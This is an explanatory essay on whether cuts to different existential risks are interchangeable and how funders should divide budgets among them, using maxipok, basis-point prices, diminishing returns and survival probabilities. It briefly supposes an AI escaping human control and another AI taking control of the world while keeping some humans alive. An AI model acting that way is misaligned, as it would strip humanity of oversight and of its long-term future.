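# Whether reductions in different existential risks are interchangeable, and what this means for dividing resources among them

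## Existential risk and what it means for two reductions to be fungible

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a possible source of such a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an artificial intelligence that escapes human control, or a very large asteroid. People who work to reduce these risks have limited money and few trained people, and they have to decide how to divide both. Many of them measure every project by how much it reduces the probability of existential catastrophe. By this measure, reductions in different risks are fungible, meaning that a reduction in one risk is as good as an equal reduction in any other.

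If reductions in different existential risks are interchangeable, a funder can divide a budget by finding the cheapest reductions, whichever risks they address. If they are not, the funder needs to know why, because some reasons only change which risk deserves the money, while others favor spreading it over several risks.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, lists the three forms Ord has in mind: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. The loss must be permanent, so a huge death toll does not by itself make a catastrophe existential. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the term "global catastrophe"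 for an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they point out that such an event is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. A catastrophe can also be existential without causing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI that takes control of the world and builds a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas.

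Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future is worth some large amount V if humanity gets through its dangers, and nothing if it does not. With an 88% chance of getting through, the expected value of the future is 0.88V. A project that raises the chance to 89% adds 0.01V and removes one percentage point of risk, or one point for short. A basis point is a hundredth of a point.

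The effect of spending "at the margin" is the effect of the next bit of spending, as opposed to the average effect of all spending so far. If the first $10 billion spent against some risk went to the best projects, the next $1 billion may achieve much less than a tenth of what the first $10 billion did. A funder with new money to give should care about what the next $1 billion would achieve.

### Maxipok and the price of a basis point

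The best-known defence of counting in probabilities comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In "Astronomical Waste" he argued that a utilitarian who wants the largest total of wellbeing, and who is neutral about taking risks, should put reducing existential risk ahead of every other aim. He later proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone pursuing the good impartially, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok it makes no difference whether the risk from war or the risk from an asteroid falls by a percentage point, because both reductions raise the chance of an OK outcome and all OK outcomes count alike.

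That last step needs an assumption, namely that likely futures are either near-worthless or near-best, and Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful as the assumption weakens. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains a formula that shows what the rule leaves out. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Write x for the action under consideration and b for a baseline in which the actor wastes the resources. If catastrophe is worth nothing, then

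gain in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain or loss from changing how good the world is if it survives. Maxipok ranks actions by the first term alone.

The essay's example is a world in which small terrorist groups could build weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If that is the only risk, the first term is 0.01 × V and the second is 1 × (−0.05V), for a net loss of 0.04V. Under maxipok, the world government would still be the right choice. Most projects that funders actually compare have much smaller side effects, but the formula shows that two projects can each cut total risk by one percentage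 point and still differ in worth, because they affect the value of the surviving world or change which worlds survive.

Linch's *.01% Fund* (2022) put a price on reducing the probability of existential catastrophe. It proposed a new funder that would look for projects that could, if everything went well, remove more than one basis point of existential risk, at between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point. The price included people's time as well as cash. Linch later described the figures as off-the-cuff, leaned towards higher ones, and by September 2022 had no real plans to start the fund. The proposal also mostly avoided AI, because Linch thought the link between a project and a numerical reduction in risk was too unclear there for the framing to help much.

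Other people have named very different prices. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, collected a number of them and reports a median that works out at about $460 million per basis point. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a piece written some years before its publication, lists answers up to $20 billion and even $70 billion, and then derives two thresholds of its own:

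- At about $5.4 million per basis point or less, a funder should pay eagerly. This is roughly the money available to the people who work on existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) divided by the total risk (7% to 30%). A community that could buy at this price throughout would bring the risk to zero just as its money ran out.
- At more than about $3 billion per basis point, a funder should refuse. This is the cost of an imaginary project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and brings risk from 100% down to 0%. A project with a worse price than that could not solve the problem even with all of humanity behind it.

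The highest figure, $70 billion, is about 13,000 times the lowest, $5.4 million. Part of the gap comes from ignorance, but a large part comes from people answering different questions. NunoSempere helps distinguish three: what the lives at stake are worth in dollars; at what price existential risk work would match the best work in global health, where about $5,000 saves a life; and how cheaply a basis point of risk reduction can actually be bought. The largest figures mostly answer the global health question. The price at which risk reduction can be bought is the relevant one for choosing among projects that all reduce existential risk, just as someone willing to pay $6,000 for good headphones should still buy the excellent pair that costs less than $500.

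Two reductions in risk can be worth the same even if one costs far more, just as gold from a deep mine costs more to dig than gold from a shallow one but sells for the same price. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cites an estimate that spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometres across would lower the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 300 billion. At that rate, a reduction of one basis point would cost $36,000 trillion. (Nobody could buy a reduction that large, since Ord puts the century's total risk from asteroids and comets at a hundredth of a basis point.) This is a good reason to spend the next dollar elsewhere, but it is no evidence that asteroid reductions and pandemic reductions aren't fungible.

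### Published estimates and a fictional pair

Published estimates of the actual risks are judgements, because nobody has observed an existential catastrophe and there are no frequencies to work from. Ord's 2020 estimates became the usual starting point. Shulman and Thornley list them alongside earlier and later ones, including those from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, the forecasting site Metaculus (as of 2025), and two surveys.

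| Source of risk | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe within 100 years | Estimates by others, often of a different event |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | Over 10% by 2070 (Carlsmith); 5% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment (median of machine-learning researchers, 2022) |
| Engineered pandemic | about 3% | 2% for extinction by 2100 (median at a 2008 conference); 7.6% for a loss of a tenth or more of humanity by 2100 (Metaculus) |
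| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 11% for a thermonuclear war before 2070, whatever its outcome (Metaculus) |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – |
| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | – |
| Asteroid or comet | 0.0001% | – |

The estimates in Ord's column span a factor of 100,000. He wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird found even that surprisingly confident for such a topic, and suspected that doubt about the order of magnitude remains reasonable after years of study. Some forecasters have given much lower estimates than those in the table. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* describes the results of a large 2022 forecasting tournament as quite low in absolute terms, but still high enough, under a string of assumptions, to justify heavy spending. The rows also mix different events. A thermonuclear war is far more likely than one that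 ends humanity's prospects for good, so the 11% in one column and the 0.1% in the other are not competing estimates of the same risk.

With numbers this uncertain, it is hard to see how any single assumption affects a budget, so a fictional case is more useful. Suppose a funder has $100 million and faces two risks over the same period, a world war (risk A) and a natural pandemic (risk B). The percentages are the chances that each will cause an existential catastrophe.

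| | Chance now | Chance if the whole $100 million goes to it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A (world war) | 10% | 9% | 1.0 point |
| Risk B (natural pandemic) | 2% | 1.2% | 0.8 point |

The numbers here are made up, and chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Both risks are far higher than Ord's figures for nuclear war and natural pandemics. Reducing risk costs the funder $1 million per basis point for A and $1.25 million for B, which is cheaper than the most ambitious threshold above. To begin with, the two risks are independent, so neither makes the other more or less likely, and returns are constant, so half the money removes half as much risk.

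The example is designed so that proportional and absolute reductions favor different risks. The budget would remove two fifths of risk B but only a tenth of risk A, so someone who thinks in proportions will be drawn to B. Counting percentage points instead leads to choosing A, because its risk falls by 1.0 point and B's by 0.8.

### Four claims in one word

A person who calls two risk reductions fungible may mean that lowering either risk by one percentage point lowers total risk by the same amount. They may also mean that every percentage point of reduction is equally valuable, that money and skill can move from one risk to the other without loss, or that a reduction by one actor can substitute for a reduction by another. These claims are separate, and a pair of risks can satisfy one but not another. Two asteroids of equal size due in the same year are a useful test because they are about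 as alike as two risks can be, while an asteroid and a war are a harder test.

Taking a percentage point off one risk takes almost a point off the total if the other risks are small. If two asteroids each have an independent 1% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is 1.99% rather than 2%, because there is a 0.01% chance that both do. Deflecting one leaves a total of 1%, a gain of 0.99 points. The same would be true of an asteroid and a war with the same probabilities. The gain shrinks when the other risks are large. A commenter on *.01% Fund* described a world with a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe in 2030 and, for those who survive that, a 99% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2040. Eliminating the biological risk raises the chance of surviving both from 0.99% to 1%, so it reduces the total risk by only a hundredth of a point, compared with a full point if there were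 no AI risk. Real estimates lie between these extremes, much closer to the case where a full point comes off. Shulman and Thornley combine risks of 10%, 3% and 5% and get about 17%, where plain addition would give 18%.

The claim that all points are worth the same is about what humanity gains from each point. It is hard to deny for the twin asteroids, because the same people survive in the same sort of world whichever one misses. Trammell, in *Which World Gets Saved*, noticed that war is different. An asteroid would destroy peaceful and violent civilisations alike, whereas a war mostly destroys violent ones. The worlds saved by a peace programme may therefore, on average, have worse futures than those saved by deflecting an asteroid, and a point off the risk of war may be worth less. Trammell offers this as a consideration and does not claim to know how large the difference is.

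Grilo raises a more general doubt about the value of reducing extinction risk by a basis point. The usual calculation assumes that the probability removed from extinction moves to futures of average value, which is enormous. Grilo thinks it more likely that the probability moves to futures only a little better than extinction, such as one in which humanity lasts slightly longer and then dies out anyway. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that averting a death usually has a large effect on life expectancy, unless it postpones the death by only moments. Another commenter, finm, compared humanity to a healthy 22-year-old castaway who must make one dangerous week-long voyage by raft and would gain decades of life by surviving it.

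Which side is right depends on whether humanity's present dangers are like that voyage, with relative safety afterward, or are the first of a long series. That is a factual question about the dangers, so I don't expect a general argument about probability distributions to settle it.

Whether two risk reductions are fungible depends on whether the world would have the same prospects after avoiding either danger. It would for two asteroids, but it may not for an asteroid and a war, because a world that has just avoided a war could soon face another.

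A further claim is that money and skill can move between risks without loss. Money, astronomers and engineers can all move easily between work on the two asteroids. Money also moves easily from asteroid work to preventing war, but an expert on orbits who transfers to arms control starts as a beginner. NunoSempere concedes in a note that money may not be what is scarce in this work, and Linch worried that a new fund might draw talented people away from AI safety. The loss from switching can justify leaving specialists where they are, even for someone who thinks every point of risk reduction is equally valuable.

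The final claim is that one actor's reduction can stand in for another's. If a foundation pays for a sky survey that a space agency has neglected, the sky is as well mapped as if the agency had paid. But if the agency would have paid anyway, the foundation's money removes no risk. NunoSempere describes a resulting game of chicken in which two funders share a favourite project but disagree about what should come next, so each gains by waiting for the other to pay for the favourite. Such substitution is harder with war, because no foundation can take a government's missiles off alert.

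Governments and donors also have reason to fund different things. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the interests of people now alive, already justifies much more government spending against catastrophes. But it gives little support to refuges meant to help civilisation recover, because they do little for the present generation. A donor who cares about the distant future therefore can't assume that a government will fund them.

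### Substitutes, complements and the rate of exchange

Economists use indifference curves to show how far one good can replace another. On a graph with the reduction in risk A on the horizontal axis and the reduction in risk B on the vertical axis, an indifference curve joins all the combinations that a person considers equally good. Moving along the curve means giving up some of one reduction for just enough of the other to make up for it.

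For perfect substitutes, the curve is a straight line. Someone who values all points equally will always swap one point off A for one point off B, so their line falls at 45 degrees. Someone who thinks a point off B is worth two points off A has a shallower straight line. The slope gives the exchange rate, which is constant along a straight line.

For imperfect substitutes, the curve bows in towards the corner where both reductions are zero, because the rate at which a person will trade one reduction for the other depends on how much of each they already have. A person with a large reduction in A and almost none in B will give up a lot of A for a little more B, but the same person will make the opposite trade when they have plenty of B and little A.

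Reductions are complements when each is worth more if the other has also been made. An extreme case is a telescope that spots asteroids and a rocket that deflects them, if neither is useful alone. The indifference curve is then L-shaped, because more rockets add nothing without a telescope. Reductions in separate risks are rarely such strong complements, but those in the earlier example of biological and AI catastrophes come close. Removing the 1% biological risk raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.01 percentage points while the AI risk is 99%, and by 1 percentage point once the AI risk is gone.

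Reductions can therefore fail to be fungible in two ways. They can be unequal, with a fixed exchange rate other than one, or they can be poor substitutes, with a rate that changes. The difference matters for dividing a budget. Suppose that a point off A is always worth half a point off B. Spending the $100 million on A is then equivalent to taking 0.5 points off B, while spending it on B takes off 0.8. The funder should switch from A to B but still has no reason to divide the money, because the comparison is the same for the last dollar as for the first. The two options tie only if the rate is exactly 0.8, in which case every split is equally good.

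Now suppose the exchange rate varies. A point off B is worth 1.5 points off A when all the money goes to A, and this falls steadily as money shifts to B, reaching 1 when all of it goes there. A dollar removes 1.25 times as many points from A as from B, so the funder should keep moving money to B as long as a point off B is worth more than 1.25 points off A. The rate falls to 1.25 when half the budget has moved, so the best split is $50 million on each risk, which takes 0.5 points off A and 0.4 off B.

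A portfolio, meaning a deliberate division of resources among several risks, therefore needs more support than the observation that some catastrophes are worse than others or that some surviving worlds are better. Those differences may only set a new fixed rate of exchange between the reductions. To justify spreading on grounds of worth, a funder has to show that this rate changes as money moves between the risks, and that the budget is large enough to move it past the point where the two risks are equally worth funding.

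## When one risk should get the whole budget

In his 1997 Slate column "Giving Your All", the economist Steven Landsburg argued that a donor who wants to do good should pick the best charity and give it everything. Many people instead spread their donations over several charities, as financial advisers recommend doing with investments. Landsburg's examples were CARE, which fights poverty, and the American Cancer Society, but his argument works just as well for existential risks.

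### Landsburg's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The donor cares about what happens to the recipients, and not about the pleasure of giving or being thanked.
2. The donor has a fixed sum to give.
3. The sum is small compared with what the recipients already have, so giving it barely changes how much good the next dollar would do at any of them.
4. The donor can rank the recipients by how much good a dollar would do, if only as a best guess.

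Suppose the donor judges that the first $100 would do the most good at CARE. That gift leaves world hunger about as large as it was, so CARE needs money almost as badly as before. The donor therefore has the same reason to give CARE the second $100, and every later $100 until the money runs out. Landsburg thought investing was different because an investor who owns no technology shares can largely fix that by buying some, and can then turn to other goals.

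He also put the argument in calculus. Let three charities have x, y and z dollars, and let the donor add Δx, Δy and Δz, which must sum to the fixed budget C. The donor cares about U, the total good done, which depends on how much each charity ends up with. If the gifts are small, then

change in U ≈ U_x Δx + U_y Δy + U_z Δz,

where U_x is the good done by one more dollar at the first charity, and likewise for the others. The sum is largest when all of C goes to the charity with the largest multiplier. *The one charity theorem* gives the same proof for any number of charities, and adds that an exact tie for first place is overwhelmingly unlikely.

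For someone choosing among existential risks, each multiplier is the number of points the next dollar takes off a risk, times the value of a point off that risk. The argument needs both to stay constant as the donor spends the money, which means constant returns and a fixed exchange rate between risks. It still works if points off different risks differ in value. In the example of the $100 million budget, all the money goes to risk A, the world war, if the points are equally valuable, and all of it goes to risk B, the natural pandemic, if a point off A is worth half as much as a point off B.

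An obvious reply is that nobody knows which risk is really the best one to work on. Landsburg answered that a best guess about the first $100 is still the best guess about the second. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, has an example that shows the arithmetic. A donor has $200 to give and two charities to choose from, and each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on whether the charity turns out to be effective. Say the first has a 60% chance of being effective and the second has a 50% chance. Giving everything to the first produces 3.2 units in expectation, and giving everything to the second produces 3.0. Giving $100 to each produces 3.1. The mixture always falls halfway between the two, so it can never beat both. (A cautious donor might still prefer it, because bad luck with one charity then does less damage, but such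 a donor has stopped maximising expected value.)

The same holds for risks. If some experts think $100 million would reduce the risk of war by two points, others think it would not reduce it at all, and the funder finds both views equally credible, the expected reduction is one point, which is still more than 0.8.

The journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objected to the second premise. He told Landsburg that he knew nobody whose giving came out of a fixed total. Someone who gives $100 to pandemic preparedness after reading about an outbreak might otherwise have spent it on dinner, in which case the gift takes nothing away from preventing war. This objection is fair for households, but it is much weaker for a foundation that sets an annual grant budget and then divides it.

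Landsburg suspected that people who split their gifts do it for their own satisfaction, and an experiment by Clair Null partly supports this. She had 200 real donors divide a gift between a charity they already supported and a set of international development charities with similar missions. The gifts attracted matching funds at rates that differed between charities. Most donors still gave to several of the development charities, and so gave up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. Null attributes about two thirds of the splitting donors' behavior to the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest to caution about how much good each gift would do. Her result explains why people split small gifts, but personal satisfaction is no reason to split for someone who cares only about how much risk remains.

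### Equal returns at the margin

The third premise fails when a budget is large enough to use up the best opportunities. Suppose the reduction in each risk is proportional to the square root of the money spent on it. Quadrupling the spending then only doubles the reduction. Spending the whole $100 million on one risk would still take 1.0 point off A or 0.8 points off B, but the first $25 million would achieve half of that.

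To find the best split, imagine that the funder has divided the money somehow and asks whether to move $1 from B to A. If the last dollar spent on A removes more risk than the last dollar spent on B, moving the dollar is an improvement. As money moves, the last dollar spent on A achieves less and the last dollar spent on B achieves more. The funder should stop when the two are equal. If points off the two risks differ in worth, the funder should multiply each by its worth first:

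worth of a point off A × points removed by the last dollar on A = worth of a point off B × points removed by the last dollar on B.

This is the rule of equal marginal returns. It has an exception. One risk should get the whole budget, as in Landsburg's argument, if even the last dollar spent on it would achieve more than the first dollar spent on the other.

Now let s be the share of the budget that goes to A. The reductions are √s points for A and 0.8√(1 − s) points for B. The rate at which A's reduction grows as s rises is 0.5/√s, and the rate at which B's shrinks is 0.4/√(1 − s). Setting them equal gives 1 − s = 0.64s, so s = 1/1.64, or 61%. Spending $61 million on A takes 0.78 points off it, and spending $39 million on B takes off 0.50. Together that makes 1.28 points, compared with 1.0 if A gets everything. (As with any two risks, adding the reductions slightly overstates the fall in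 the total.)

Every point of risk reduction is equally valuable in that calculation, so the funder would trade a point off A for a point off B at any time. Even with this complete fungibility, the funder still ends up spreading the budget across risks, because the cheap ways of reducing A run out.

If a one-point reduction in A is worth half as much as a one-point reduction in B, the same steps give 0.25/√s = 0.4/√(1 − s), and A's share falls to 28%. The lower value moves money from A to B, but both still get funding because returns diminish. The next table repeats the calculation for curves that bend more or less sharply.

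| Doubling the money multiplies the reduction by | A's share if all points are equal | Points removed at that split | A's share if a point off A is worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (constant returns) | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.87 | 90% | 1.01 | 1% |
| 1.74 | 75% | 1.06 | 9% |
| 1.41 (square root) | 61% | 1.28 | 28% |
| 1.19 | 57% | 1.52 | 35% |

With gently diminishing returns, the best split gives nearly the whole budget to one risk and achieves barely more than giving it everything. A funder who splits the money 90% to 10% under those conditions has to run a second programme to gain a hundredth of a point. With sharply diminishing returns, spreading the money gains a lot, but the exact proportions matter little. In the square-root case, an even split removes 1.27 points, nearly as much as the best split, so a funder needn't worry about whether to choose 50% or 61%.

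The square root favors spreading the budget in one artificial way. Its curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the first dollar spent on any risk always looks very effective. Real work often starts slowly, since an office with one employee may achieve less than half as much as an office with two. If returns increase throughout, the rule of equal marginal returns picks out the worst split. Suppose the reductions are proportional to the square of spending. The last dollars spent on A and B then achieve the same when A gets 44% of the money, but that split removes only 0.44 points, while giving everything to A removes 1.0. A funder therefore has to know that returns diminish before applying the rule.

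### How fast returns diminish

Nobody has measured these curves for existential risks. The most common guess is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending achieves as much as the one before. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposes this as a general tendency for fields that contain many different problems, such as a research area or a set of related policy campaigns. It limits the claim to a reasonable range of spending and to problems that are one-off and not too similar.

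Suppose the cost of solving a problem is equally likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million, between $10 million and $100 million, or between $100 million and $1 billion. Spending the first $10 million gives a one-in-three chance of success. Raising the chance to two in three takes another $90 million, and making success certain takes another $900 million. Cotton-Barratt argued that expected benefits should often scale in roughly this way when a problem's difficulty is unknown, and then extended the reasoning to whole fields. If a field has many problems whose costs differ by factors of ten, and people solve the cheapest ones first, the number of solutions grows in the same way.

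Under logarithmic returns, the effect of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already in the field. If one risk receives ten times as much money as another, the next dollar should go to it only if doubling its funding would reduce risk more than ten times as much. The same rule determines how to divide the whole budget. If doubling spending on A removes 1.25 times as many points as doubling spending on B, A should have 1.25 times as much money, or 56% of the total.

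Cotton-Barratt pointed to evidence from drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research, where people can count the results of spending. We have no such count for work on existential risk, so the evidence supports a logarithmic curve there only by analogy.

The logarithmic curve is also doubtful because it assumes ignorance about a problem, and people often know something about it. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine against it, but anyone could see that $2 million would never pay for vaccinating billions of people. A logarithmic curve would have implied that going from $1 million to $2 million was as useful as going from $100 billion to $200 billion.

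The philosophers Côté and Steuwer make a broader objection. They argue that effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, assumes that a charity's benefits vary continuously with the scale of its work, and that this is false in many contexts. When benefits come in large steps, the value of the next dollar is a poor guide to dividing a budget. Suppose an arms-control campaign that would reduce A and a vaccine plant that would reduce B each cost $60 million, and neither is useful until it is complete. The funder with $100 million can complete one, but would achieve nothing by splitting the money evenly.

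In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi also criticises the movement's reliance on diminishing returns and "low-hanging fruits", and ties this to the complaint that it neglects large-scale institutions. The criticism matters more for war than for asteroids, because a treaty may need years of effort before it has any effect, while each part of the sky that astronomers search is useful on its own.

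Returns may also diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* considers logarithmic returns a fairly conservative assumption for altruistic projects. It points out that someone who suddenly has $2 million to give will find the second million much harder to use well than the first. With time to plan, the same person can find better uses for the second million, though still not quite as good as those for the first. Returns therefore diminish faster for a funder allocating next month's money than for one deciding which fields to build over ten years, so the long-term plan can be more concentrated than the short-term one.

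### Paying to find out

So far we have assumed that the funder knows, at least on average, how much each dollar achieves, but early spending can improve that knowledge. Brian Tomasik recommends trying many new charities to see which work best, instead of guessing in advance and backing a single one. He compares this to the explore-exploit problem in computer science, where a program repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payoffs. A good program sometimes chooses a lever that looks worse than the others, in case it is actually better.

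Suppose again that returns are constant, and that $100 million would certainly reduce A by 1.0 point. The funder thinks the same money is equally likely to reduce B by 1.4 points or by only 0.2. The average is still 0.8, so without further information everything should go to A. But suppose the funder first spends $10 million on B and learns from this which figure is right. If it is 1.4, the rest of the money also goes to B, and the total reduction is 1.4 points. If it is 0.2, the first $10 million reduces B by 0.02 points and the remaining $90 million reduces A by 0.9, for a total of 0.92. The average of the two outcomes is 1.16 points, which is better than the 1.0 from spending everything on A immediately.

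If the funder learns nothing from the pilot, it goes back to A and expects 0.98 points, a loss of 0.02. So the pilot is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-nine chance of revealing the answer.

That condition may still be hard to meet for existential risks. A charity that distributes bed nets can count malaria cases, but nobody can observe the probability of a world war falling from 10% to 9.9%. The funder has to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether a new test detects an outbreak earlier or whether two governments install a hotline and use it. These signs are better evidence of whether a project did what it promised than of how much the risk fell. Learning is therefore a good reason to try several projects against one risk, and a somewhat weaker reason to spread money across several risks. It also justifies spreading only while the funder is learning. In the example, all the money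 left after the pilot goes to one risk.

### Small donors, large funders and everyone together

Whether a donor should fund only one risk depends heavily on the size of their budget. Suppose others have already spent $50 million on each risk, and the square-root curves apply to total spending, whoever pays. The next $1 million would reduce A by 0.71 basis points if spent there, or B by 0.57. A donor with $10,000 should give it all to A, since a gift of that size changes neither figure noticeably. A remains the better choice until it has received another $28 million. A new funder with $100 million should give about $72 million to A and $28 million to B.

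Even with diminishing returns, then, someone with $20 million to spend might have no reason to split it. Buchak makes the same point about charities in general. Diminishing returns justify splitting only if the two options are close enough that the donor's own money can change which one is the better use of the next dollar.

Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that, in simple cases, a donor maximises expected value by giving to one charity. He rejects risk aversion as a reason to split donations because he thinks people should not be averse to risk when choosing on behalf of others. He finds several reasons to split in more realistic cases, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions and not to typical individuals. One of his reasons, as Buchak reports, is that money given to one charity can change what another achieves. If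 one charity diagnoses a disease and another cures it, a donor able to expand both may do more good by funding both.

In an earlier paper, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences*, Snowden (2015) again favors a single charity for a one-off gift. But he concedes that someone who expects to give for decades might reasonably avoid risk in the short term, so as not to become discouraged and give up. This reason concerns the donor's psychology, and it would apply even if every point of risk reduction were identical. A foundation whose staff and trustees might become discouraged after a string of failures could make a similar argument.

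Practical costs also support Snowden's conclusion. In *Give to multiple charities?*, jefftk (2013) retells a story about an elderly man who sent $3 checks to 75 charities. Each check cost more than $3 to process, so his $225 left the charities worse off. But jefftk thinks very large donors definitely need to divide their giving. *Philanthropic diversification*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a donor can also run into diminishing returns by giving to a very small charity. This is quite likely to happen to a donor who funds work on existential risk. A gift of $200,000 is tiny compared with all spending on pandemics but might double the budget of a three-person research group. The donor may then want to fund two groups, though both could be working on the same risk.

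Small donors can collectively behave like one large funder without meaning to. In an online discussion with JP Addison, another participant points out that if all effective altruists agreed on the best organisation and gave it everything, it would have more money than it could use well, and some of them would do more good by giving to the next best. Suppose 10,000 donors with $10,000 each, or $100 million in total, face risks A and B, and there is no other money in either field. If they all follow Landsburg's advice at the same time, using the same estimates, A gets everything and they remove 1.0 point instead of 1.28.

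Donors don't each need to divide their money to fix this. If 6,100 of them give only to A and 3,900 give only to B, the community reaches the best split. Donors who give one after another and can see the running totals will get close to this without coordinating, because each will choose whichever risk is the better place to give at the time. The problem remains when donors give simultaneously or can't see what others have given. Each could then give $6,100 to A and $3,900 to B, or give everything to A with a probability of 61% and otherwise to B. The expected total for the community would be almost the same either way.

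### When one gift displaces another

Landsburg proposed a test for people who split their gifts. Suppose you plan to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the cancer society tomorrow, then hear that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. Would you skip CARE and move on to the cancer society? He expected most people to say no, and concluded that they cared more about their own giving than about the recipients.

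The test also works well for funders of existential risk work. If a foundation spreads its money because of diminishing returns, it should count $10 million that another foundation spends on preventing war much as it would count its own spending, and shift its own plans toward the pandemic risk. If it gives each risk a fixed percentage regardless of what others spend, it needs another justification, such as keeping expert staff in both fields.

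But when funders respond to each other in this way, the effect of a gift becomes harder to trace. Budolfson and Spears write the good done by a donated dollar as a product:

good done per unit of activity × activity per dollar of the charity's budget × change in the charity's budget per dollar donated.

Charity evaluators concentrate on the earlier factors. Budolfson and Spears warn that the last factor may be a "hidden zero", because the charity's budget may end up the same with or without the gift. The product would then be zero, however effective the charity is. A 2016 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives three reasons to expect this at the charities that effective altruists recommend most. Those charities can use only a limited amount of money, large donors follow the same recommendations or similar evidence, and those donors have far more money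 than the charities need.

Both arguments concern charities like those in global health, where a few rich funders will cover any shortfall. They also apply to existential risk wherever funders do the same. Even then, a gift that leaves the charity's total budget unchanged may still achieve something, because the large funder will spend the money it saves elsewhere.

Suppose a large funder has divided $100 million between A and B in the best way, $61 million to $39 million, and a small donor adds $1 million to B. The large funder notices and moves $0.61 million of its own money from B to A, which restores the best split for the new total of $101 million. Spending on A has risen by $0.61 million and spending on B by $0.39 million, the same result as if the donor had given to A. As long as the donor and the funder agree about how much a one-point reduction in each risk is worth, the donor loses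 nothing and doesn't need to choose between A and B.

If the donor and the large funder disagree, the large funder can undo much of the donor's choice. A donor who thinks a point off A is worth half a point off B would want the whole $1 million to stay in B, but the large funder will move most of it to A. The same kind of disagreement leads to the game of chicken that NunoSempere described, in which each funder waits for the other to pay for a project they both favor. The donor can avoid this problem by supporting work that the large funder doesn't fund at all, because the large funder then has no money there to withdraw. That work may look less cost-effective than the large funder's favorite projects, but it can still be the better choice because the donor's money stays there.

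## Survival as a product of probabilities

The calculations so far have mostly added the reductions in different risks, which slightly overstates the fall in total risk. The error is tiny when all the risks are small, but when one is large, it can change which of two projects looks better. Reductions in separate risks are also complements, because lowering one risk is worth more if humanity is likely to survive the others.

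### How separate risks combine

A survival probability is the chance of getting through a given risk, or through all of them together, without an existential catastrophe. Let s_1, s_2 and so on be the survival probabilities of the separate risks, and S the probability of getting through them all. If the risks are independent, so that getting through one does not change the chance of getting through another, then

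S = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n.

The probabilities multiply because humanity survives only if it gets through every risk. In the example with the $100 million budget, the chance of getting through risk A, the world war, is 90%, and the chance for risk B, the natural pandemic, is 98%. So S is 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2%.

Now suppose a funder raises one of the survival probabilities, s_i, by a small amount δ. The other factors stay the same, and multiplied together they equal S/s_i. Therefore

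gain in S = (S/s_i) × δ.

The gain is larger when s_i is lower, so cutting a larger risk by one percentage point raises S more than cutting a smaller one by the same amount. With only two risks, S/s_i is the survival probability of the other risk. Cutting A by one point adds 0.98 points to S, because the cut makes no difference in the 2% of cases where the pandemic destroys humanity's prospects anyway. Cutting B by one point adds only 0.90 points, because the war destroys those prospects in 10% of cases. One point off A is therefore worth about 1.09 points off B (0.98/0.90). A third independent risk would shrink both gains in the same proportion and leave this ratio unchanged.

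| Use of the $100 million | Survive A | Survive B | Survive both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not spent | 90.0% | 98.0% | 88.20% | – |
| All on A | 91.0% | 98.0% | 89.18% | 0.98 points |
| Half on each | 90.5% | 98.4% | 89.05% | 0.85 points |
| All on B | 90.0% | 98.8% | 88.92% | 0.72 points |

Under simple addition, A was 1.25 times as good a use of the money as B. Under the product, that ratio rises to 0.98/0.72, or about 1.36, so risk A still gets all the money.

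S rises in the same proportion as the chance of surviving each risk. Spending the budget on A would raise that chance from 90% to 91%, an increase of 1.1%, while spending it on B would raise it from 98% to 98.8%, an increase of 0.8%. The budget would remove a larger fraction of B than of A, but cutting a small risk by a large fraction hardly changes the chance of surviving it.

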